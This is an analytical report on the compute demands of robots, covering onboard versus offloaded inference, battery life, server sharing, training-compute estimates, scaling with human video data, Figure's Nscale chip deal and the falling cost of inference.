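Pohland and colleagues found that the larger onboard chips could drain a robot's battery up to 160% faster. They compared this with a Stretch 3 that sent its data elsewhere through a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer that uses about 6 watts. Stretch 3 has a 216 watt-hour battery, and its sensors and motors use about 30 watts, so:

battery life = 216 watt-hours ÷ (30 watts + the computer's power)

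A 160% faster drain means the robot uses about 94 watts, 2.6 times the 36 watts it uses with the Raspberry Pi. The onboard computer uses about 64 of those 94 watts.

| Computer on the robot | Its power | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, sending data to a server | 6 W | 6.0 hours |
| Jetson Thor at its lowest setting | 40 W | 3.1 hours |
| Computer implied by the 160% figure | 64 W | 2.3 hours |
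| Jetson Thor at its highest setting | 130 W | 1.4 hours |

Power draw is a bigger problem for small robots. TurtleBot 4's battery holds 26 watt-hours, which a Thor would use up in under 40 minutes even at its lowest power setting, not counting the power for driving the wheels.

Large robots lose much less running time to an onboard computer. Chiam and colleagues put a humanoid's battery at about 2,000 watt-hours and its power use in normal motion at a few hundred watts. If the body uses 300 watts, a humanoid would run for about 6.2 hours with a 25-watt wireless computer and 4.7 hours with a Thor at full power, a loss of about a quarter, compared with more than three-quarters for Stretch 3. The battery argument for moving computation off the robot is therefore strong for light machines and fairly weak for humanoids, at least while their models fit on a Thor. A data-centre chip could not go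 on board, because it uses 1,200 to 1,400 watts and needs liquid cooling.

Offloading moves this energy use elsewhere but doesn't necessarily reduce it. If one such chip serves seven robots, each robot's share of its power is 170 to 200 watts, more than a Thor uses.

### Moving the work off the robot

A robot can send its images to an edge server in the same building or to a distant data centre, but the network adds delay in both cases. Pohland and colleagues ran π0.5 on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine, and the robot arms completed 80% of handovers over an ideal connection. Adding a highly variable delay that averaged 10 milliseconds each way cut this to 70%, and cut success on the navigation task from 100% to 80%. Replacing the desktop with an A100 brought handovers back to 80%, because the faster chip made up for the network delay.

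The team concludes that a few tens of milliseconds of delay can reduce accuracy by over 10%. If these tests also used twenty attempts each, 80% and 70% differ by two handovers, which could easily be chance. A drop is plausible, since a longer delay on the Orin AGX reduced accuracy far more, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

Bandwidth is the other constraint. Lossless video from the SO-101 arms' three cameras, at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, required about 100 megabits a second. Compression cut this to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second, but the arms then succeeded less often. Pohland and colleagues put the performance loss from compression at nearly 20% for both manipulation and mapping.

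Their mapping test shows which kind of detail is worth sending. The team counted how many of the 59 objects identified in the full-quality map were also identified in maps made from reduced video.

| Video sent | Megabits per second | Objects still found |
|---|---|---|
| 640 × 480, 15 frames a second | 20.3 | reference |
| 640 × 480, 10 frames a second | 13.7 | 91.5% |
| 320 × 240, 15 frames a second | 5.4 | 84.7% |
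| 160 × 120, 15 frames a second | 1.7 | 81.4% |
| 640 × 480, 1 frame a second | 1.8 | 71.2% |

The last two rows have almost the same number of pixels per second, but many low-resolution images preserved more of the map than a few high-resolution ones. At Gemini's default of one frame a second, a moving robot's map would lose more than a quarter of its objects, while cutting the resolution sixteenfold lost less than a fifth.

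In March, Microsoft's researchers concluded that no single arrangement suits every robot. Their September follow-up, *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics* (2026), supports offloading more firmly, as a way to improve task success and efficiency and to run more advanced models.

Companies also disagree about where to run their models. Figure runs Helix entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs its newer 5-billion-parameter model, π0.7, on a single H100 data-centre chip. Chiam and colleagues expect most general-purpose robots to use both approaches. The planner, which can tolerate a wireless delay, would run in a data centre, and a small model on the robot would handle fast control and take over when the connection fails.

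### Sharing one server among many robots

A robot's computer is idle for much of the time, because a model like π0.5 computes for a fraction of a second and then waits while the arm moves. A shared server can use those gaps for other robots. It can also process several requests together, as Pohland and colleagues did on an A100:

| Model | One request | Four together | Speed-up over one at a time |
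|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (answers questions about images) | 1.22 s | 1.37 s | 3.55 times |
| π0.5 (controls the arms) | 63 ms | 158 ms | 1.60 times |
| CLIP (matches images with words) | 76 ms | 263 ms | 1.16 times |
| Depth Anything (estimates distances) | 72 ms | 273 ms | 1.06 times |
| SAM (outlines objects) | 366 ms | 1,448 ms | 1.01 times |

Four robots sharing an A100 would each wait about as long for π0.5 as if they had their own Thor. With perfect scheduling, the A100 could produce about 25 chunks a second, enough for twelve robots that each need two a second, but some requests would then queue. Language models gain most from sharing, and the vision models that build maps gain almost nothing. Chiam and colleagues expect the throughput of models like π0 to rise nearly in proportion to the number of robots served together, but the measured throughput on the A100 was only 1.6 times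 as high with four robots.

World action models barely benefit from processing requests together, since a single DreamZero request already fully occupies the chip. Chiam and colleagues found that a B300, one of NVIDIA's larger data-centre chips, could serve up to seven robots, one after another. With seven, 99% of requests came back within 1.16 seconds, less than the 1.6 seconds of movement that each prediction provides. The test assumed a server on the same site and used a single refinement step, and the team did not check whether the robots would still perform well.

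By their figures, a B300 has about fourteen times the computing power of a Thor, so each of the seven robots sharing one used the equivalent of two Thors. DreamZero needed twenty, and nearly all of the difference comes from its making seven predictions a second, while these robots made one every 1.6 seconds. A robot that checks its surroundings only every 1.6 seconds might not notice a cup slipping until it had hit the floor. By their estimate, sharing a chip starts to use a smaller amount of advanced silicon than putting a Thor in each robot at roughly seven robots per chip. The break-even point for memory is about five.

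Sharing a chip fails when urgent work has to queue behind heavy work. Pohland and colleagues ran π0.5 and the VLMaps mapping software on the same A100. With the chip's normal scheduling, π0.5 took 75% longer to respond. When both ran at once without limits, it took 230% longer. Reserving 90% of the chip for π0.5 cut its slowdown to 3%, but each map update then took 261% longer because the mapping software couldn't use the reserved part even when it was idle.

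The wireless network has the same weakness. As the team added robots that each sent 50 megabits a second over Wi-Fi, the average round-trip time for another device rose to nearly 25 milliseconds and varied widely. A fleet therefore needs spare capacity in both the chip and the network, so sharing saves less than one would expect from the idle time.

### Cars

A car has to run steering and braking onboard because it handles more camera data than any of these robots and cannot stop whenever a connection drops. The eight 1.2-megapixel cameras in one generation of Tesla's hardware, running at 36 frames a second, would produce about 350 million pixels a second, 12.5 times as many as the SO-101 arms' cameras. Sending that data without loss, at the same number of bits per pixel, would take about 1.25 gigabits a second for every car on the road. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car also travels three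 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

NVIDIA sells carmakers a computer called DRIVE AGX Thor, which is related to the Jetson Thor. If it has the T5000's 8-bit rating and reaches 65% of it, it could run a model with 3 billion active parameters at about 56,000 tokens a second, or 194 for each camera image. Gemini's tile rule would give each image 1,032 tokens. The car could not run a small general model on every image at that level of detail, so its developer has to compress the images about fivefold or use a smaller network built for driving. Compression on that scale is normal in robotics, where Chiam and colleagues give a range of tens to a few hundred tokens per frame.

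Carmakers also want language models onboard, to power cabin assistants and to reason about unusual situations. NVIDIA's *Build Next-Gen Physical AI with Edge‑First LLMs for Autonomous Vehicles and Robotics* describes software that runs them on both Thor computers. The software supports mixture-of-experts models and models with recurrent layers, such as Nemotron 2 Nano, which can switch between quick replies and long reasoning. Mixture-of-experts models suit Thor fairly well because it has a lot of memory relative to its speed.

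### What the computation buys

Autonomous machines have come furthest in driving. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed fourteen robot tasks for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works* and found that navigation was the most mature skill, already in commercial use on roads, in warehouses and under water. They explain that navigation tolerates more error, since a robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass.

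Results for handling objects vary widely:

| Task | Reliability | Speed | Evidence from new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking items in warehouses | over 99% | close to a person's | little needed, as the warehouse suits the robot |
| Folding napkins (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% over 24 hours | about 60% of a person's | several new locations |
| Folding clothes (Physical Intelligence) | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | 5 to 10 times slower, or worse | 50 new items in a new home |
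| Sorting packages (Figure) | about 95% over one hour | about 4 times slower | none |
| Using a key (Physical Intelligence) | about 52% across a set of similar challenges | about 5 times slower | none |

Reliability in this table is more closely related to the simplicity of the setting than to the size of the model. Rivière and Denain consider speed a minor obstacle, because a robot can work for twenty hours a day or while its owner is out. They see the main obstacle as transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks.

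Transfer to unfamiliar places is the best reason to put a large model in a robot, but there is little evidence that computation alone provides it. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on data from between 3 and 104 locations. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally rose with the number of locations, until the model did about as well as one trained in the test homes. All the versions were the same size, so the improvement came from more varied experience and required no extra computation on the robot.

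Even so, robots still fail often. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 on tasks missing from its training data. The model succeeded in 29% of tasks that resembled familiar ones and 17% of tasks with a new structure, an average of 24%. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index.

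But robots have needed fewer senses than experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of the challenge that included turning a key admits that he "wildly underestimated" robots that use only cameras. He had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both without one after training on more demonstrations. This weakens mithils3's case for streaming touch as video, although touch might still help, since the success rate was near 52%.

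The largest AI models could in principle supply the missing generality. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Claude plays robotics* by connecting chat models to simulated and real robots. When the models controlled a simulated arm directly, they completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They succeeded much more often when they instead supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed each movement for the chat model to accept, change or replace.

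On familiar tasks, every chat model still did worse supervising MolmoAct than MolmoAct did alone, often because it overrode good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete by itself, some of the newer models helped, and Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant share. The tests did not include more recent models such as Claude Opus 5, and scores had generally improved from one generation to the next.

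Using more computation per decision, through longer reasoning, made little difference to most models. Giving a model a pointer that identified the object under it and its distance helped much more, raising Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks. Deleting most of the earlier images and actions from a model's context did little harm and sometimes improved results, so a supervising model may not need the long memory that makes always-on observers so computationally demanding.

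Speed is a harder problem. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models computed. Balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. That rate is also about twenty to forty times too slow for the slower half of Helix.

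## Computation used in training

The computation described so far is used to run a finished model. Training the models that control robots has taken little computation by the standards of the AI industry, and researchers disagree about whether that will last.

### What the largest robot models used

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that control robot arms and hands. It compared the largest of them with frontier models, the AI models of any kind that used the most computation in their time. By August 2025, its trend line for robot manipulation was at about 1% of the line for frontier models. The last column of the table below uses a rough figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for the computation a human brain performs in its first 32 years.

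| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | 1/16 |
| Helix (Figure) | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² | 1/11 |
| GR00T N1.5 (NVIDIA) | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | just over half |
| Cosmos-Predict1-7B, adapted to a robot arm | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 times |
| PaLM-SayCan (Google) | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 times |
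| Grok 4, a general model (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 500 times |

Individual models often differ by much more than a factor of 100. Training Grok 4 took about 860 times as much computation as training GR00T N1.5 and 8,200 times as much as training π0.5. The trend line for robots reached 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, which is more than any robot model from that year in the dataset used.

Even these totals overstate how much computation went into training for robotics. Epoch AI counts all the training behind any parameters that affect what the robot does, including other teams' training on text and photographs. The total for Google's RT-2 includes the training of the vision-language model it started from and of the two earlier models from which Google built that one. PaLM-SayCan ranks so high because its total includes the training of a large language model, which it used unchanged.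 Training on robot tasks took much less computation. The most in the cases Epoch AI examined was about 10²³ FLOP, for GR00T N1.5. However, the totals leave out the computation developers use to run simulations or generate artificial training data.

All the robot models in the table used between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP in training, the range that Carlsmith's brain estimates imply for a lifetime. GR00T N1.5 used more than three times the 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP estimated for a five-year-old, but it cannot do what a five-year-old does. Either the brain performs more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate, or a child learns far more from each operation than models do with current training methods. The second seems more likely, because Grok 4 used 500 times the central estimate for a lifetime and general models still lag well behind people on live video.

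Epoch AI's survey ended in July 2025 and omits models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose developers published too little to estimate the computation used in training. Robotics companies have since announced much larger training sets, but they usually report the hours of data rather than the number of operations.

### Why predicting video takes more computation

The robot training that uses the most computation involves world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* explains that world-action models build on them. A vision-language-action model only has to produce movements, but a model that generates video has to predict every patch of several future images, including parts irrelevant to the task. It also needs varied footage to learn how cloth folds or liquid pours. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest of NVIDIA's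 Cosmos world models took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly five times as much as GR00T N1.5 and fifty times as much as π0.5.

The amount of computation follows from a simple rule. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations as running the model, so training needs roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, compared with two for inference:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens × passes through the data

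For a million hours of video, the result depends mostly on how finely the developer samples the video and on the size of the model:

| Training set-up for one pass through a million hours | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 tokens a second, 7 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10²² |
| 10 frames a second at 256 tokens each, 7 billion parameters | 9.2 × 10¹² | 3.9 × 10²³ |
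| 10 frames a second at 256 tokens each, 100 billion parameters | 9.2 × 10¹² | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |

*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents an example of current practice, a November 2026 run that trained a world-action model on 50,000 hours of egocentric video, which is filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task. The run started from an open video generator with 5 billion parameters and lasted 100,000 steps. Each step used 8,192 clips of nine frames, or about 820 million clips in all. The run took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP if each clip became 1,000 tokens, or 1.2 × 10²³ if each became 5,000. Neither figure includes the training of the original video generator, and both are well below GR00T N1.5's total.

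Much of the computation used to predict images may be unnecessary. Ma, Li and colleagues trained two models on the same 1,000 hours of video. One predicted only the video, while the other also predicted the filmed person's hand movements for about half of the footage. They then gave both models the same robot training and tested them against unfamiliar backgrounds. With longer training on the video, the video-only model's success rate stayed near 13%, while the other model's rose from 30.0% to 40.4%.

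In *SALA*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a short code for the change between two images instead of predicting pixels. Adding more human video, up to 2,678 hours, steadily reduced its errors in predicting robot movements. *EgoStudy* (2026) compared the two main types of model and found that world-action models generally predicted robot movements more accurately, but vision-language-action models improved more as the amount of human video grew. If the lighter designs catch up, robot training will need much less computation than if it relied on the large world models.

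### The argument that data is the limit

Some of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train models hundreds of times larger, so Epoch AI doubts that a lack of chips or money keeps the robot models small. It suggests that these companies don't yet have enough robot data to use more computation effectively, and that robot hardware may also hold them back. If so, they could scale up quickly once they had the data.

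The usual way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot through a task while it records the images and movements. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the largest openly available dataset of this kind at only 3,500 hours. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the group behind *Open-HumanWAM*, estimates that all public robot datasets together hold at most about 20,000 hours. DROID, one of the better-known sets, contains 350 hours, which took 50 people a year to collect.

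Teleoperation is expensive because every hour of data needs a robot, a trained operator and a prepared scene. Even a cheap station costs about $20,000. Teleoperation is also slow because the robot arms move cautiously and often stand still. In Ma, Bi and colleagues' data, 100 hours of teleoperation contained about 8,000 separate movements, compared with about 45,000 in 100 hours of people working with their own hands.

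In May, a start-up called Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free. Its cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies.

Simulation can also ease the shortage of data, by turning computation into data. Figure taught its humanoid to walk by running a virtual copy through years of practice in a few hours. Hands are harder to simulate. In 2017, a simulated robot needed 50 hours of practice with detailed hints to learn to hammer a nail, but only about six after seeing 25 human demonstrations. The Allen Institute for AI later generated 5,704 hours of simulated practice in 94,200 virtual settings. A model trained on this practice could put an apple on a plate with a real robot arm, but the researchers did not try cloth, rope, food or tight insertions, because simulators still handle these poorly. If simulators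 improve, data will become less scarce and robot training will take far more computation than Epoch AI's totals show.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known comparison of machine and human data in 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumed that the two million nerve fibres leaving the eyes each carry about ten bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

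The largest language models of the time had trained on about 10¹³ tokens of text, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so by his count the child had taken in about fifty times as much data. He concluded that AI cannot reach human intelligence by learning from text alone.

His multiplication is correct, but ten bytes a second is close to the most an optic nerve fibre can carry. Zheng and Meister's maximum of 10⁸ bits a second for each eye gives 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes over the same four years. Their lower estimate for ordinary viewing, 10⁷ bits a second, gives a tenth of that, which is still about seven times as many bytes as the text. But the text is larger when both are counted in tokens. At ten frames a second and 256 tokens per frame, 16,000 hours of video comes to 1.5 × 10¹¹ tokens, less than a sixtieth of the number in the text. Neither bytes nor tokens measure how much a learner can use, and neighbouring video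 frames repeat most of their content.

Developers now have far more video than any child sees. Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of egocentric video, over 60 times the hours a child has been awake by age four, and hopes to reach 10 million. Its robots still fail many tasks. Recorded video leaves out a child's own exploration. LeCun's comparison supports training on more than text, but it doesn't show how many hours of video would be enough.

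### What happened when developers added data

Robotics companies and universities have now run enough experiments to test whether more data helps. Most of them first train a model on a large, general dataset (pretraining), then on a small number of demonstrations for a particular robot and its tasks (post-training).

The start-up Generalist made the strongest early claim in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025), which describes pretraining on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better, so using more data also required a larger model. Generalist fitted a power law to the results, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion. Under the heading "Robotics is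 No Longer Limited By Data", it reported collecting over 10,000 new hours every week.

The company's own numbers partly contradict that heading. Its system could read 6.85 years (about 60,000 hours) of recordings in a day, so it could read the whole collection in four and a half days. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

In April 2026, Generalist introduced GEN-1, which it pretrained on half a million hours recorded with wearable devices and no robot data. After about an hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate across three tasks: servicing a robot vacuum, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a version without pretraining averaged 19%. The comparison with the version without pretraining helps show the effect of pretraining, but the improvement from 64% to 99% is weak evidence about the effect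 of scale. GEN-1 also had a better training method, learned by trial and error, and used new techniques while running. Generalist chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on everything the company has tried.

Ma, Bi and colleagues ran a more controlled test in June 2026. They pretrained the same world-action model on between 100 and 5,000 hours of either human video or teleoperated robot data, then post-trained each version on 1,500 demonstrations from 15 robot tasks. They measured how far each version's predicted movements were from the real ones, on those 15 tasks and on 25 others.

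| Pretraining data | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human video, 100 hours | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| Human video, 5,000 hours | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| Robot data, 5,000 hours | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

More robot data reduced errors on familiar tasks but had no consistent effect on new ones. More human video reduced errors on both, probably because it shows many more places and activities than robot data does. On a physical robot, the model pretrained on human video succeeded in 90.0% of attempts with objects it had never seen, while a model pretrained on neither human nor robot data failed every time. The physical trials did not include a model pretrained on robot data, so the study's only direct evidence that human video works better than robot data comes from prediction errors.

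*Open-HumanWAM* reported success rates in November. Ma, Li and colleagues post-trained each model on 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. They then ran every task 50 times under the same conditions as the demonstrations, and again with new backgrounds and table surfaces.

| Test | 100 hours of human video | 10,000 hours | Average gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
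| Same conditions as the demonstrations | 71.2% | 80.0% | 4.4 points |
| New backgrounds and table surfaces | 25.2% | 58.1% | 15.9 points |

With no human video, the model succeeded 69.5% of the time under the original conditions. The first 100 hours of video raised that rate by less than two percentage points, and a hundred times as much video raised it by almost nine more. The gain was much larger against new backgrounds, where a home robot would need it most.

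The researchers also found that 1,000 hours of human video gave better results than 5,000 hours of robot data in every test. Adding hours from new places and tasks helped more than adding hours from the same ones. The results carried over to a physical robot. When the tablecloth and lighting changed, the success rate of a model trained without human video fell to 2.5%, compared with 67.5% for the model trained on 50,000 hours of it.

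Other groups have found the same upward trend over different ranges. In *EgoScale* (2026), researchers increased human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and the prediction error fell along an almost perfect logarithmic line that also tracked success on physical robots. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese company JD, combined 53,000 hours of human video with 11,000 of simulation and 8,000 of robot data, and its scores had not levelled off at the largest amount. Two of the experiments are detailed enough to compare step by step:

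| Experiment | Hours of training data | Success or score |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Act 2.0, one robot, tasks without specific training | 300 | 17.1% |
| | 1,200 | 22.6% |
| | 5,000 | 27.3% |
| | 30,000 | 44.1% |
| DYNA-2, 14 tasks after robot training | 1,000 | 20% |
| | 10,000 | 28% |
| | 100,000 | 45% |
| | 1,000,000 | 53% |

The results for *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) rose faster towards the end than a logarithmic curve would. They rose for 19 of its 20 groups of skills, but the robots failed all 240 attempts to work a zip.

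The DYNA-2 figures come from Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, which notes that Dyna designed, ran and scored its own tests and has not released the model. Success at turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours of video and then reached 90% at a million. An average that rises smoothly can hide skills that appear suddenly, so it is a poor guide to when a robot will learn a particular skill.

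### What a logarithmic gain means for computation

Ma, Li and colleagues' results fit a line of the form:

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours of video)

The gain from each tenfold increase in video is b, which is 4.4 points under the original conditions. If the line continued past the data, going from 80% to 90% would take about 180 times as much video, or 1.8 million hours, and reaching 99% would take about 19,000 times as much, or 190 million hours. To record 190 million hours in a year, more than 32,000 people would have to film sixteen hours a day.

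Computation does not have to grow as fast as the data. The researchers trained every model for 100,000 steps but used larger batches for larger collections, from 512 clips per step at 100 hours to 4,096 at 10,000 hours. A hundredfold increase in video therefore took eight times as much computation, or about 2.8 times as much for each tenfold increase. The table shows both proportional growth and this slower growth, starting from the 10,000-hour run, which took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP if each clip became 1,000 tokens.

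| Target success rate | Video needed | Compute if every hour gets the same training | Compute at 2.8 times per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 million hours | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 99% | 190 million hours | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |

The highest figure is less than half of the computation used to train Grok 4. If the model stays at 5 billion parameters, as the calculation assumes, a robotics company would run short of video long before it ran short of chips. But Generalist's experience suggests that larger datasets need larger models, and a model a hundred times as large would multiply every figure by a hundred.

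Better design can also replace a lot of scaling. Ma, Li and colleagues built a second version of the model that generates the future video first and then works out the robot's movements from it. They also changed how the model records hand positions. Without any human video, this version succeeded 87.9% of the time under the original conditions, more than the first design achieved with 10,000 hours. Adding human video barely improved that result, but success against new backgrounds rose from 49.1% with 100 hours to 73.2% with 50,000. However, generating video before each movement takes more computation on the robot or its server.

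According to Epoch AI, the training compute of the largest robot manipulation models has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2018, or tenfold roughly every eighteen months. If data grows in step with computation, logarithmic gains mean steady progress of a few points every eighteen months. Developers who want that progress to continue have to keep multiplying their spending, so demand would keep rising until a few more points were no longer worth ten times the price. The value of those points depends on the task. Going from 98% to 99% success halves the failures, which could be worth a lot to a restaurant whose robot breaks plates but very little to a warehouse that already has someone on hand to fix mistakes.

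### Figure's 100,000 chips

The humanoid maker Figure is betting that robot training will need computation on the scale of frontier models. It signed a deal on 3 September 2026 with Nscale, a company that rents out AI computing, for up to 100,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips in Barstow, Texas, starting in the second half of 2027 (Nscale, 2026). Figure initially committed $3.5 billion and intends to raise that above $6 billion. eWeek's *Figure AI Commits $3.5B to Nscale Compute for Its Humanoid Robot Push* notes that Figure had raised less than $2 billion in total, though it does not have to pay the full amount upfront.

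Figure describes itself as "largely bound by data and compute". A week before saying this, it announced Index, a project to record human activity for training. Figure says Index produces 35 minutes of data every second. If that pace held around the clock, Index would gather about 50,000 hours a day and a million hours in under three weeks.

The chips set an upper limit on how large a single training run could be. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists the training speed of one Rubin chip in several number formats, and they match the ratings that NVIDIA gives for a 40,000-chip data centre. A 90-day run lasts 7.8 million seconds:

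100,000 chips × 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP

No training run keeps its chips at full speed, because they wait for memory, for each other and for repairs. The figures in the last column assume that the chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

| Number format | Rating per chip (petaFLOP/s) | 90 days at full rating (FLOP) | 90 days at 40% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 4-bit training format | 35 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
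| 8-bit | 17.5 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 16-bit | 4 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

At 8-bit precision and 40%, the run would use about 11 times as much computation as Grok 4 and about 60,000 times as much as Epoch AI's estimate for the original Helix. This is an upper limit, because Figure may never take all 100,000 chips and will need some for experiments, simulation and smaller models. If the price per chip stays the same, the first $3.5 billion will pay for fewer than 60,000.

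Figure probably could not use that much computation in one training run with a model of today's size. Suppose it had 10 million hours of video, sampled at ten frames a second and 256 tokens per frame. One pass through that video with a 7-billion-parameter model, the size of the larger of the two models in the original Helix, takes about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 8-bit figure at 40%. Using the whole amount in one pass would take a model with about 10 trillion active parameters. Ten passes would reduce that to about a trillion, and more detailed video would reduce it further. The deal therefore makes sense only if Figure expects to train much larger models, generate a lot of its own training data, or run many experiments. Much larger models would be hard to run on board the robots, as Figure does with Helix, so it would probably have to train a large model in the data centre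 and use it to teach a small one.

### Borrowing perception from general models

Robots may not need enormous training runs of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) notes that robotics companies mostly build on small vision-language models, because these already understand instructions and recognise objects well enough, so new frontier models do little for robots at present. Past some level of ability, though, a frontier model might control robots itself or greatly improve how developers train robot models. Either would bypass the present approach of collecting more data and training a larger robot model. Forecasts that extrapolate from robot experiments would then underestimate the pace of progress.

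Some evidence suggests that robots can already make use of models trained for other purposes. PaLM-SayCan reused an entire language model in 2022. In Berman and colleagues' tests, Claude Mythos Preview helped a robot model with new tasks, though chat models were slow and did poorly when they controlled an arm directly. Training mainly on text, images and code may also teach a model little about how hard to squeeze a tomato, which hours of recordings of people handling objects are meant to teach.

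If the argument is right, robots would need much less training compute of their own, because they would share general models that would be trained anyway for other users. Forecasters could then overstate demand by counting the same training run more than once. Under Epoch AI's rules, the training compute of each robot model built from Grok 4 would include Grok 4's full 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so ten such models would seem to need 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP even though xAI had done that work only once.

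Saving computation in training this way would increase the computation needed in use. A frontier model has far more active parameters than the small models now on robots, so processing each token from a robot's cameras would take more computation for as long as the robot worked. A developer could avoid much of this extra computation by calling the large model only in unfamiliar situations, or by using it to train a smaller one, which would still require a separate training run, though a smaller one.

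## How fast the cost per machine is falling

A robot that needs a data-centre chip to itself costs too much for most homes, but the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling fast. Some of the savings come from using smaller models or processing fewer tokens, which lowers the FLOP/s needed to run each machine. Better chips perform the same operations for less money and electricity, so they don't change demand in FLOP/s. A forecast of that demand will therefore be too low if it also subtracts the gains from new chips.

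### Where the savings come from

Better training methods let a small model match an older, larger one, so each token takes fewer operations. They also make training cheaper. The online post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests the training compute needed to match an existing model could fall as much as 60-fold a year, but its sample omits commercial models whose training compute is unknown.

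In distillation, a developer has a large model write out answers and reasoning, then trains a small model to imitate them. The arithmetic per token falls roughly in proportion to the number of active parameters. A slightly less able model can cost much less. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) puts mid-priced models at about 90% of the ability of the best ones for a sixth of the cost.

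Lower precision helps because storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data a chip has to fetch and roughly doubles the speed of its arithmetic. The software company IntuitionLabs lists speed-ups of 1.56 times for one 8-bit method and 2.3 times for another. Developers cannot repeat this improvement every year, because going from 16 bits to 4 gives roughly a fourfold gain and leaves few bits to remove.

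Serving software, which shares a chip's time among requests, can greatly cut the cost of running a model without changing it. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chip fetches the large model's weights once instead of several times. IntuitionLabs reports that this is two to three times faster and produces identical output. NVIDIA's updates to one software library made its GB200 chips up to five times faster within four months on requests that need quick replies, according to IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026).

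Estimates of the gain from new chips vary with the test. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of the H200, a chip from NVIDIA's previous generation, Hopper. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 runs up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as the H200, and IT-Online reports up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt. Because a GB300 uses more power than an H200, the per-megawatt gains would be smaller than Epoch AI's figure if everything else were equal. They are larger because they come from favourable cases, mostly quick replies from very large models, where a rack of 72 linked chips has its greatest advantage.

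Multiplying all these gains together would overstate the total. IntuitionLabs warns that the figures it collects are comparable only if the model, precision, batch size and number of simultaneous users match.

### What a fixed level of ability costs

The newest measurement is in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer Epoch AI report. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games. They counted the cost of all the tokens each model used, so a model with a low price per token could still be expensive if it used many more tokens.

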